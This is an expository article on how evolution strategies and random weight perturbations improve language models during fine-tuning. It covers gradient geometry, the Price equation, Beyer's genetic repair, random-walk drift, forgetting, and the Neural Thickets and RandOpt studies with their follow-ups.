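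Critics also question Hanson's measure of success. He warns that groups such as the Amish and Mennonites double every twenty years and could dominate the world in a few centuries. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, so they would need a little over 14 doublings, or nearly 290 years, to reach eight billion. Few growth rates have lasted that long, and a commenter on the post suggests that growing Amish communities might split and rediscover liberal values. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the projection is right, selection would be working as it should, with a fertile culture replacing an infertile one. Hanson replied that people value things about their present culture that would be lost, and that the fall of such a global culture would probably do widespread damage.

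Reproductive success is no longer the standard in that reply. A commenter on *Abstraction Worsens Drift* makes the same point by noting that most people alive in 1500 would have been horrified to see women vote and own land, yet few people today would want that change undone. Cultures with too few children and converts to replace their members will eventually disappear, whatever anyone thinks of them. But we can't tell from birth rates whether a particular change in values is a loss.

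## How gradients and evolution strategies find a direction

Mutations arise without regard to whether they help, so natural selection can find a good direction only by trying variants. Neural networks usually learn by calculating a good direction before each step. Evolution strategies fall between these two methods. They score random perturbations of a network's weights and use the scores to choose a direction. Until recently, few researchers expected them to work on language models with billions of weights.

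### Gradient descent

Gradient descent changes all the weights of a network at once, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If θ is the list of weights and L is the loss, each step is

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. An algorithm named backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, estimate that the backward pass costs twice as much as running the network forwards. A gradient with seven billion components therefore costs about as much as three forward runs. Nudging each weight separately and scoring the result would take seven billion runs.

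The learning rate η has to suit the curvature. In a quadratic valley, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.1, a step removes a tenth of the distance. If ηλ is more than 2, the weights overshoot the minimum by more each time. In a flat direction, λ is zero and the weights don't move.

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of training examples. The estimate is right on average, and its error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 100 examples has a tenth of the error of a single example but takes 100 times the computation. Over many steps, the errors partly cancel while movement along the true gradient adds up. Close to an optimum the gradient is small, so the errors make the weights wander around the optimum unless the learning rate falls.

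Some scores have no useful gradient. Most tiny changes to a language model's weights leave its answer to a maths problem unchanged, but one more can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Reinforcement learning gets around this by varying the answers, and evolution strategies do so by varying the weights. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a gradient step makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

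### How much of a random step is useful

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For any direction in n dimensions, the squared cosines with n perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so each squared cosine is 1/n on average. If the gradient is one of the axes, a random direction's typical cosine with it is therefore 1/√n, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and about 1/84,000 in seven billion.

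A method that only compares scores could try a short random step and its opposite, and take the better one. It would always move uphill, but would gain only about 1/84,000 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. Averaging N random directions, each weighted by its score, raises the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient to about √(N/n), where n is the number of weights, as long as N is much smaller than n. A cosine of about 0.7 requires as many perturbations as there are weights.

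The cosine exaggerates the problem, because sideways movement reduces the gain only in directions where the objective curves. Suppose that k directions have equal curvature, the rest are flat, and the gradient lies among the curved ones. With the best step length, an exact gradient step reaches the top at once. Formulas in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) imply that a step averaged from N perturbations gains about N/(N + k + 1) as much, if the scores are exact and the perturbations small. For N = 30, that is 73% with ten curved directions, 23% with 100, and four billionths with seven billion. Flat directions don't affect this fraction, so for a given N it depends on the effective dimension, here k, rather than the number of weights.

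Several findings suggest that the effective dimension is low in fine-tuning, where researchers train an existing language model further on a particular task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters could work as well as adjusting every weight. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites an experiment in which updating only 13 parameters was enough to learn mathematical reasoning tasks. *CurvZO* (2026), which presents a training method, similarly assumes that a tiny subset of weights has high curvature, but does not measure this directly.

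Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested whether larger models need more perturbations. They drew 240 small perturbations for each of several models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and calculated the gain from picking the best of N. For every size of model, the gain levelled off at an N of around 30 to 40. This is weak evidence by itself, because the best of 100 draws from a bell curve is only 2.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.0 for the best of 30. It is more informative that the curves stayed in the same place as the models grew 14-fold, because they should have shifted if every weight added a direction that mattered.

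### The evolution strategies update

Rechenberg's early algorithm tried one random change at a time, but later versions combine a whole population of changes. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues used populations of 10,000 to train networks that were tiny by today's standards. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with up to eight billion weights using a population of only 30. Each round has four steps:

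1. Draw N random perturbations ε₁, ..., ε_N. Each contains one number per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiply them by a noise scale σ and add each to a copy of the parent model, which gives N offspring θ + σεᵢ.
2. Score every offspring on the same set of problems. Call the scores R₁, ..., R_N.
3. Standardise the scores: Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ_R)/σ_R, where μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the N scores.
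4. Average the perturbations, weighted by their standardised scores, and move the parent: θ_new = θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where α is the step size.

Suppose four offspring score 70, 72, 74 and 76. Their mean is 73 and their standard deviation about 2.2, so their weights are −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The parent moves towards the perturbations that scored 74 and 76 and away from the other two. The parent's own score does not enter the calculation, so the update would be the same whether it was 60 or 90.

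The method needs no backward pass, which saves memory. The computer also doesn't have to store 30 lists of billions of random numbers, because it can regenerate each list from the seed used to create it.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Alibaba's seven-billion-weight Qwen model solved 31% of the puzzles before training, 67% after evolution strategies and 53–54% after GRPO. Evolution strategies raised the smallest Qwen model from 0.1% to 14%, while GRPO never got it above 0.5%. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies added 36 percentage points and GRPO added 21.

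Such a wide lead may be specific to these models and this puzzle. With a newer four-billion-weight Qwen model, Hoy and colleagues found a gap of only four points on Countdown, 79% to 75%. They estimate that evolution strategies used 11 times as much computation. The abstract of the first version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* listed sample efficiency among the method's advantages, but the abstract of the conference version leaves it out.

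Evolution strategies can work on jagged scores because they climb a smoothed version of the objective. Define J_σ(θ) as the average score of all the models that random perturbations of scale σ could produce from θ. Its gradient is

∇J_σ(θ) = (1/σ) × the average of R(θ + σε) ε,

where R(θ + σε) is the score of a perturbed model. This average exists even if R jumps up and down. The four-step update is a rough estimate of it, rescaled by the standardisation.

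### The Price equation

The update also resembles natural selection. In 1970 George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, published a general equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is its number of offspring, and w̄ is the average of w. E is the average over individuals, and Δz is the difference in trait value between an individual's offspring and the individual itself. If taller plants leave more seeds, the covariance between height and number of seeds is positive, which raises the average height. The second term covers all changes between parent and offspring, such as mutation.

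In evolution strategies, the standardised scores always add up to zero, so the weighted average in the last step is itself a covariance:

θ_new − θ = α × Cov(R, ε)/σ_R.

Each weight therefore moves in proportion to how strongly its random changes covaried with the score. In the first term of Price's equation, the average of each trait likewise moves in proportion to how strongly the trait covaried with number of offspring. In both cases, variants that do worse than average shift the average away from themselves.

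Natural selection and evolution strategies differ in the size of the step. When variants hardly differ in fitness, the covariance in Price's equation is small and the population hardly moves. Evolution strategies divide by the spread of the scores, so the step is just as long when the differences are tiny or due to chance alone.

Evolution strategies also differ from natural selection in what happens to the variants. A natural population consists of its surviving variants, including any harmful mutations they carry. An evolution strategy discards all 30 offspring and builds a new parent that need not resemble any of them. It then draws fresh perturbations at the same scale, whereas natural selection uses up variation that only mutation can replace. If every mutant in an asexual population were worse than its unmutated parent, selection would favour the parent and the population would not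 improve.

### Better models from worse offspring

Dailey and colleagues found that evolution strategies can keep improving a model even when almost none of its offspring score higher than it does. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Qwen model for 500 steps on Countdown and, separately, on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, with 30 perturbations per step, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. At first, a substantial share of the offspring scored higher than the parent. Partway through training this share fell to almost zero, but the parent kept improving. The same happened with OLMo 2, another seven-billion-weight language model, and with a network of 60,000 weights that learned to recognise handwritten digits from a random start.

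The effect was strongest when every step used all 800 training problems, as in the main experiments. Smaller batches make the scores noisier, so a few offspring beat the parent by luck. Dailey and colleagues mostly measured scores on the training problems, but report that the effect can also occur on held-out problems.

The offspring are worse because of curvature. Near a peak, a random perturbation of scale σ lowers the score by σ² tr(Q)/2 on average, where tr(Q) is the sum of the curvatures. Dailey and colleagues measured this drop by perturbing saved copies of the model from different stages of training, 300 times per copy at each of nine noise scales. In the untrained model, the average score hardly changed with the noise scale. After 100 steps, larger perturbations consistently lowered it. After 500 steps on Sudoku, the offspring at the noise scale used for training scored several standard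 deviations below the parent.

These low scores still show which directions are better. In seven billion dimensions, the lengths of random perturbations differ by less than one part in 100,000. If the curvature is spread over many directions, it lowers every offspring's score by about the same amount, and subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss. The remaining differences depend partly on the slope. As a check, Dailey and colleagues compared how the same 300 directions scored at different noise scales. Directions that scored relatively well at large scales also tended to score well at small ones, although the correlation weakened as the difference between the scales grew.

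A single perturbation still points almost entirely sideways to the gradient. Averaging preserves the small part along the gradient because perturbations with a positive part tend to get positive weights and those with a negative part tend to get negative weights. The sideways parts are unrelated and largely cancel. If the scores reflect only the slope, the update has an average length of α along the gradient and a typical length of α√((d − 1)/N) sideways, where d is now the number of parameters. Adding more perturbations shortens the sideways part without changing the average length along the gradient.

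With curvature included, the parent's expected gain is approximately

αρ|g| − α² tr(Q)/2N,

where |g| is the steepness and ρ is the correlation between an offspring's score and how far its perturbation points along the gradient. The second term is the cost of the sideways movement. With α equal to half of σ and N equal to 30, it is 1/120 of what the average offspring loses. If the offspring score six points below the parent on average, the parent's own sideways movement costs it only 0.05 points, and even a weak slope can outweigh that.

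The round peak with 100 traits shows the same effect. At distance 1 from the optimum, a mutation of length 0.6 helps about 0.1% of the time and lowers the objective by 0.18 on average. In a batch of 30 such mutations, none helps about 96% of the time. Averaging the 30 as described, with α at half the noise scale, still raises the parent's objective by about 0.025.

Dailey and colleagues also tested whether the average does better than the single best perturbation. At each step they took the best of 30, scaled it down to the length of a normal update, and moved the parent along it. The model improved on Sudoku, but clearly less than with the full average. According to the formulas, the best of 30 typically lies about two standard deviations along the direction of higher scores. Scaling it down by √30 should leave only 0.37 of the average's useful movement, with the same amount of sideways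 movement.

In a further test, they varied the number of perturbations per step, or population size. As the population grew, the gain from a single update rose and then levelled off, at a population of about 30 for the language model, while the updates kept getting shorter. The formula predicts this once the harm from sideways movement is negligible. This also explains why a population of 30 can be enough despite giving a very poor estimate of the gradient.

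The result corrects part of Liang and colleagues' explanation that evolution strategies work by finding some perturbations that improve the model. This cannot be how the later steps work, because by then no perturbation in the population improves the model. Their explanation may still apply to the early steps, since they measured models before fine-tuning and used smaller perturbations.

### The best noise scale

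Smaller perturbations would produce offspring that sometimes beat the parent. But when Dailey and colleagues tried noise scales of 0.0001 and 0.00025 on Sudoku, the model learned much more slowly. This is because accuracy on the 800 problems jumps up and down along a straight line through the space of weights, over distances much shorter than a normal perturbation. The scores of offspring very close to the parent therefore differ mostly because of these jumps. The slope has more influence farther away, but at still greater distances curvature makes the scores misleading too.

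If σ_ξ is the standard deviation of the jumps and we treat them as random noise, the best noise scale is

σ* = (2σ_ξ² / tr(Q²))^(1/4).

Making the jumps four times as large only doubles the best noise scale. Dailey and colleagues compared models after 300 steps of Sudoku training, and those trained with intermediate noise scales did best, as the formula predicts.

At σ*, the average offspring scores about √r/2 standard deviations below the parent if the slope contributes little to the spread of scores. Here r = (tr Q)²/tr(Q²) is the effective number of dimensions used earlier for mutations, with importance measured by curvature alone. If r is 100, the gap is five standard deviations. The best of 30 offspring is typically only two standard deviations above average, so all 30 are typically worse than the parent. An effective dimension of 100 is also low enough for 30 perturbations to make good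 progress, so Dailey and colleagues' result is compatible with Liang and colleagues' evidence that few directions matter. The bad offspring are a side effect of using perturbations large enough to make the slope detectable, and do not cause the improvement.

Scoring outputs only as right or wrong is another reason to avoid very small perturbations, which may leave the score unchanged. Some versions of the method test each perturbation together with its opposite and compare the two scores. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a tie gives no direction. If 90% of pairs tie, a step needs 29 pairs for a 95% chance that at least one pair differs.

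### Genetic repair

Dailey and colleagues call their finding a "previously unknown mechanism" and a paradigm shift in optimisation. The mechanism is in fact at least thirty years old. In 1995 Hans-Georg Beyer, who developed much of the mathematical theory of evolution strategies, analysed algorithms that average the best μ offspring to form the next parent. On a round peak with n dimensions, at distance d from the top, the new parent gains approximately

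cσd − σ²n/2μ,

where c is how many standard deviations above average the chosen offspring score. This has the same form as Dailey and colleagues' formula, since the steepness of a round peak is d and its curvatures add up to n. Beyer named the effect genetic repair. The useful parts of the chosen mutations reinforce one another, while the harmful parts mostly cancel, which allows the algorithm to use much larger mutations. He proposed it as an explanation of what recombination does in evolution strategies, and suggested that sex might bring a similar benefit in nature.

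Beyer's formula already implies that an algorithm can make good progress even when practically every offspring is worse than the parent. If it averages the best eight of 30 offspring, for example, the noise scale that maximises the gain puts the parent nearly five standard deviations above the average offspring. Beyer's 1998 paper *Mutate Large, But Inherit Small!* analyses a way of coping with noisy scores, in which the algorithm tries large mutations and moves the parent by a scaled-down copy of the best one. Dailey and colleagues' best-of-30 test is essentially the same method, though they do not cite him.

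They credit *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) with suggesting earlier that single steps of this kind were possible under idealised conditions. They add evidence that the effect lasts for most of a training run in real networks, and measurements of curvature, jaggedness and population size that explain it. These results are valuable, but they extend an existing theory to language models rather than overturning one.

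### The random walk in weight space

The sideways movement only partly cancels out, and it builds up over a training run. To study the effects, Hoy and colleagues trained a four-billion-weight Qwen model with evolution strategies and with GRPO on four tasks, each with 200 training problems.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
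| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

Evolution strategies and GRPO reach similar accuracies with different weights. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in turn, evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with only 2–4% for evolution strategies. The overall changes made by the two methods were nearly at right angles to each other.

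A random walk predicts the distance closely. After T steps, the average squared distance from the start is

α²Td/N,

where α is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of perturbations per step. Averaging N perturbations gives each weight a random change with variance α²/N. The squared changes add up over d weights and, because successive steps are independent, over T steps. Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with 4.02 billion weights. For 100 steps, the formula gives a distance of 86.8, and they measured 87.3. For all 400 steps it gives 173.7, and they measured 173.0. In a longer run of 500 steps, the squared distance grew within 4% of the predicted rate for both the Qwen model and a Llama model, from the American company Meta. With GRPO, the distance levelled off after about 50 steps.

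Because the scores are standardised, the model would move about as far from its starting point even if all the scores were random. The distance it has moved therefore doesn't measure how much it has learned.

Dailey and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate how much of each step is wasted. In their seven-billion-weight model, the useful part of a step has a length of at most α, and the wasted sideways part has a length of α√(7,000,000,000/30), or about 15,000α. The sideways part is therefore at least 15,000 times as long as the useful part. They calculated this ratio from the formula and did not measure it.

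The ratio falls over many steps, for the same reason that weak selection eventually outweighs genetic drift. If the gradient kept the same direction for 500 steps, the ratio would fall by a factor of √500, to about 700 to one.

The model tolerates a surprising amount of random movement. After 500 steps, each weight has typically wandered about 0.002 from where it started, yet a single random perturbation half that size makes the trained Sudoku model much worse. The wandering does less harm because it happens gradually, while scoring continues. If it moves the model in a direction that harms the task, later offspring that move back score higher, and the following updates partly correct the error. In directions that do not affect the task, the walk continues uncorrected. In Hoy and colleagues' model of the process, the variance settles at a fixed level in directions with moderate curvature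 and grows without limit in flat ones. Consistent with this, models with weights anywhere on the straight line between the two trained models performed about as well as those two.

Correction is slow in weakly curved directions, so some damage can still accumulate there. Liang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 100 school-level maths problems, and its score on them rose and then fell. They reproduced the pattern in a simple quadratic model with 16 strongly curved directions and 112 weakly curved ones. The strongly curved directions produced quick gains, and noise then built up in the weakly curved ones. Larger populations reduced the later decline. GRPO showed a similar but noisier pattern, so the problem is not unique to evolution strategies.

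### Effects on other abilities

The scores can correct only damage that affects the training task. A direction that is flat for Countdown may matter for chemistry, and nothing stops the random walk from moving along it.

Hoy and colleagues found some harm of this kind. After training on all four tasks in turn, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen slightly, to 78.3%, with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Training for 300 steps per task instead of 100 clearly damaged what the model had learned from earlier tasks. In the smaller Llama model, even 100 steps caused such damage. Its accuracy on Countdown fell from 37% to 20% with evolution strategies while it learned the other three tasks, but rose from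 38% to 40% with GRPO. However, Hoy and colleagues ran the Llama comparison only once, and results for the Qwen model varied considerably between runs.

Other studies disagree about how serious the problem is. Hoy and colleagues report that *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found much more forgetting with evolution strategies than with GRPO in models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Qiu and colleagues had earlier found that, when they trained a model to give shorter answers, evolution strategies changed its general behaviour less than GRPO did at similar scores. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, a 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 42.9% on four held-out tests before training, 44.0% after evolution strategies and 45.6% after GRPO, so evolution strategies seem to have caused little forgetting.

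These experiments differ in their models, tasks and amounts of training, and the random-walk formula suggests that the amount of training matters a great deal. The formula also suggests that doubling the population would limit the damage, by halving the squared distance that the model wanders. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps would also halve it, and would leave the total useful movement about the same. Either change doubles the computation, and evolution strategies already used 3.7 times as much as GRPO in Hoy and colleagues' 100-step runs.

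## When random guessing improves a trained model

Evolution strategies need hundreds of rounds of scoring and averaging to improve a language model. In March 2026, Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola of MIT reported in *Neural Thickets* that a single round of guessing can be enough. They added random noise to the weights of language models that had already been through long training, and found many variants that did better than the original on a given task. This looks like a counterexample to the rule that random changes to something well optimised usually make it worse.

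### How common are better variants?

Gan and Isola measure this with a quantity they call solution density. Let s(θ) be the score of a model with weights θ, and let ε be a perturbation that changes each weight by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The solution density is the probability that the perturbation raises the score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

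They estimated the density for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, with σ = 0.005. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, none of 500 variants of the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) matched the original model's score, while 64% of the variants of the largest (32 billion) matched or beat their original's. On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the previous section, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Density also rose with model size when they counted only variants that gained at least five percentage points.

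A share of 64% is less dramatic than it sounds, because about half of the variants would match or beat the original even if the noise had no effect on ability and scores merely fluctuated. Still, on a smooth peak the share should be below half, because curvature lowers the average score. A share above half suggests that the task score curves upwards around the largest models, which Gan and Isola describe as sitting in a valley of accuracy. The original may also have been slightly unlucky on the test questions, which would raise the share because every variant is compared with the same measured score.

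The fixed noise scale complicates the comparison between model sizes. If larger models tolerate the same noise better, density will rise with size even if really useful variants are no more common. Greater tolerance can't easily explain the rise in variants that gain five points or more, but it may explain part of the rise from zero.

### Why a trained model has better neighbours

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous mixture of material, not just Countdown puzzles. The parameters that work best for the whole mixture may not be the best for any one part of it.

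Suppose training maximises a weighted sum of k scores, w₁f₁ + ... + w_k f_k, one for each kind of text. At the optimum, the gradients g₁, ..., g_k of these scores cancel out:

w₁g₁ + ... + w_k g_k = 0.

A model at a peak for a mixture of tasks need not have a zero gradient on any single task. Every small perturbation lowers the mixture score or leaves it unchanged, but the model may still be on a slope for one task. Nearly half of all small perturbations would then improve that task's score, as they do away from the optimum in Fisher's model. This fits Dailey and colleagues' finding that random variants rarely beat the parent once training had optimised the Countdown score itself.

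The equation also implies that when a small step raises the weighted score on one task, the weighted scores on the others combined must fall by the same amount, apart from the effects of curvature. This is only an illustration, because benchmark tasks are not literally parts of the training mixture, and most of the models had been trained further to follow instructions.

Gan and Isola found that good variants tend to be specialists. They ranked 500 variants on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. The result is 0 if the same variants lead on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. This number was higher for larger models. But measurement errors in the scores also push it towards 1, and unrelated rankings don't by themselves show that a gain on one task causes a loss on another.

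To see what produces good neighbours, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue a curve from its first part. They then made 1,000 random variants of the network and looked for ones that could continue a particular straight line. The outcome depended on the training:

- **No training.** Small perturbations hardly changed the output. Larger ones did, but none of them continued the line well. Gan and Isola call this the needle-in-a-haystack regime.
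- **Training on many kinds of curve**, including sine waves, straight lines and square waves. The original network often misjudged which kind of curve it had been given. Its variants continued the curve in many different ways, some of them close to the line. This is the thicket regime.
- **Training on straight lines only.** The original network was already almost perfect, and no variant could improve on it. This is the plateau regime.

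The third case is the usual one near an optimum, where the test uses the same objective as training. The second case suggests that varied training matters, at least in a small network. Gan and Isola leave open whether variety is also what matters in language models, and which part of training creates the good variants.

### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned their finding into a training method, RandOpt:

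1. Draw 5,000 random perturbations of the weights, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each variant on the same 200 training problems.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Run all 50 on each new question and take the most common answer.

Each variant is drawn independently, so this is random search around the trained weights, followed by one round of selection. All the variants can run at the same time. On a cluster of 200 processors, the method took 3.2 minutes with 2,000 variants and reached 70% on Countdown using OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion weights.

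The table compares RandOpt with evolution strategies and the reinforcement learning method GRPO, all using the same amount of training compute. All figures are percentages of correct answers for the Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights.

| Task | Original | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt | Evolution strategies with 50 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 10.0 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
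| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.8 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Competition maths | 58.6 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Programming | 69.5 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| Putting story sentences in order | 54.7 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Chemistry | 38.5 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |

RandOpt beats GRPO and ordinary evolution strategies on the three mathematical tasks but does worse than evolution strategies on the other three. The mathematical results overstate its advantage, because it uses 50 answers to each question while the other methods use one. With 50 votes, evolution strategies do about as well on these tasks. Gan and Isola take RandOpt's success as evidence that adapting a well-pretrained model is easy, whichever method one uses, and do not claim that RandOpt is the better method.

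Running 50 models on every question takes a lot of compute. To avoid this, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on answers from the 50 variants. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 59% on GSM8K before this training and 75% after it, compared with 76% when the 50 variants voted. The extra training took about 2% as much compute as the search.

Some of the improvement was only in how answers were formatted. With the three-billion-weight model on GSM8K, 19 percentage points came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in a format the grader rejected. Another 12 points came from questions it had got wrong. RandOpt barely improved GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and scored near zero when it started from untrained weights.

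### The same gains from a frozen model

A vote among 50 variants can beat the original even if no single variant is much better. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each variant independently gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote of 50 is then right about 92% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 8% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions where the right answer is the most common one.

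Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, asked whether the noise has to be in the weights. They first repeated the original experiment with Gan and Isola's code and OLMo 3. Their final accuracies were within 3.7 points of the published ones on six of seven tasks, and 6.8 points higher on the seventh, Countdown. They then perturbed only one component of the network's first block of layers, which still gave at least 85% of the gain on Countdown.

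Finally, Dufour and colleagues left every weight unchanged. A language model writes by giving a score to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. They made variants of the model by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. Each variant had its own set of random numbers, which stayed the same throughout every answer and across all questions. One variant might always slightly favour "therefore" and another "so". As in RandOpt, they made 5,000 variants, kept the 50 that did best on 200 problems, and took a vote among their answers.

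They also tested plain sampling, in which the unmodified model answers each question 50 times, choosing its tokens partly at random. This method uses voting but no selection. The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model and task | Original | Noise in the weights | Noise in the token scores | Plain sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
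| Qwen2.5 1.5B, school maths | 60.4 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, competition maths | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, chemistry | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

Across four models and seven tasks, the two kinds of noise gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 comparisons. Each kind did better in three of the other six. Plain sampling was often as good as either, but it did worse on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight model, where a typical answer was too unreliable for voting alone to work well.

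Plain sampling scored much lower in the original study. For the three-billion-weight model on Countdown, Gan and Isola reported 12.8% with 50 votes, whereas Dufour and colleagues obtained 56.1%. Gan and Isola had cited RandOpt's lead over such voting as evidence that perturbing the weights did more than recover answers the model could already give. That argument is much weaker if ordinary voting works this well.

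Noise in the weights also affects the answers only through the token scores. For small noise, the scores change roughly in proportion to the change in the weights. At σ = 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 90% of the cases in which noise changed the highest-scoring token.

### What the rival explanation leaves open

Dufour and colleagues show that RandOpt's success is not good evidence for specialists hidden in the weights, because varied answers, selection and voting can produce nearly the same gains. In another test that supports this, they averaged the selected variants' weights instead of combining their votes, and OLMo's score on Countdown rose only from 66.6% to 68.4%.

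Solution density is a separate matter because it counts single variants, without a vote. Gan and Isola measured it at σ = 0.005. Dufour and colleagues' account of how weight noise acts applies poorly to those measurements, since their approximation predicted only 47% of changed tokens at σ = 0.004 and 25% at σ = 0.006. Their largest language model also had only seven billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities in a model with 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may exist in the weights, and argue only that RandOpt's gains do not require it.

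One of their arguments against such structure is weak. They found that the 50 best perturbations of OLMo were no more similar in direction than random ones. But even if all 50 lay two or three standard deviations along the same helpful direction, the cosine of the angle between any two of them would be only about one in a billion in seven billion dimensions, far too small for this test to detect.

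### Looking for one good variant

If a model has many better neighbours, the best of a large sample should be a good model by itself. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, using Qwen2.5 models with up to three billion weights. On Countdown, the largest of these models scored 15.5%. The best of 1,000 random variants scored 18.9% on average over several runs, while a vote among the top 20 scored 50.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining variants.

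They also tried Bayesian optimisation, a more efficient search. Unlike RandOpt, it uses earlier draws, fitting a statistical model to their scores to choose the next candidate. They restricted the search to 64 random directions and a variable noise scale. With 200 candidates, it found single variants about as good as those RandOpt found with 1,000. Its average was higher in five of six comparisons, but most of the differences were smaller than the usual variation between runs. On competition maths, both methods chose variants that scored below the original.

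One run suggests that much better variants exist but are hard to find. It produced a single model that scored 34.5% on Countdown, compared with an average of 19.7% over all ten runs. Later runs never found that region again, even when they searched the same 64 directions.

Selection itself causes part of the difficulty. In one GSM8K run, Cendra and colleagues tested all 200 candidates on new questions. Among the lower-ranked candidates, those with higher selection scores also did better on the new questions. Near the top, selection scores rose another eight points, to 88%, but accuracy on new questions stayed flat. The highest scores partly reflected luck with the 200 selection problems. An accuracy of 80% measured on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of 200 would score nearly eight points above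 its true accuracy. The actual overestimate should be smaller because the candidates all answered the same questions. Using 1,000 selection problems improved the results of both the best and the worst runs by about 2.5 points.

Dufour and colleagues saw the same thing with OLMo on Countdown. Their best single variant gained 11 points on the problems used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones.

### A test on 18 models

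In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the search on 18 language models. For each model, they drew 300 variants at several noise scales, scored them on 32 problems from GSM8K, and tested the best 20 on another 64. They called a variant an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least ten percentage points on the new problems.

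They found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the selected variants qualified, but the share was 87% in the three-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and at most 3% in ten of the others. Six of the eight models above 3% were versions of Qwen, the family that Gan and Isola had used to measure solution density. Size alone did not predict success. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights had a share of only 12%, perhaps partly because a strong model has less room for a ten-point gain.

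These are single models tested on new questions, so voting cannot explain their gains. Correcting the format errors that Gan and Isola found may explain some of the gains, particularly in the three-billion-weight Qwen model, where it produced more than half of RandOpt's gain.

Gröger and colleagues also looked for variants with nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, writing like a pirate, using bullet points or copying the input. Only 1.3% of the selected variants qualified. No model had an expert in French or pirate speech, although training can produce both.

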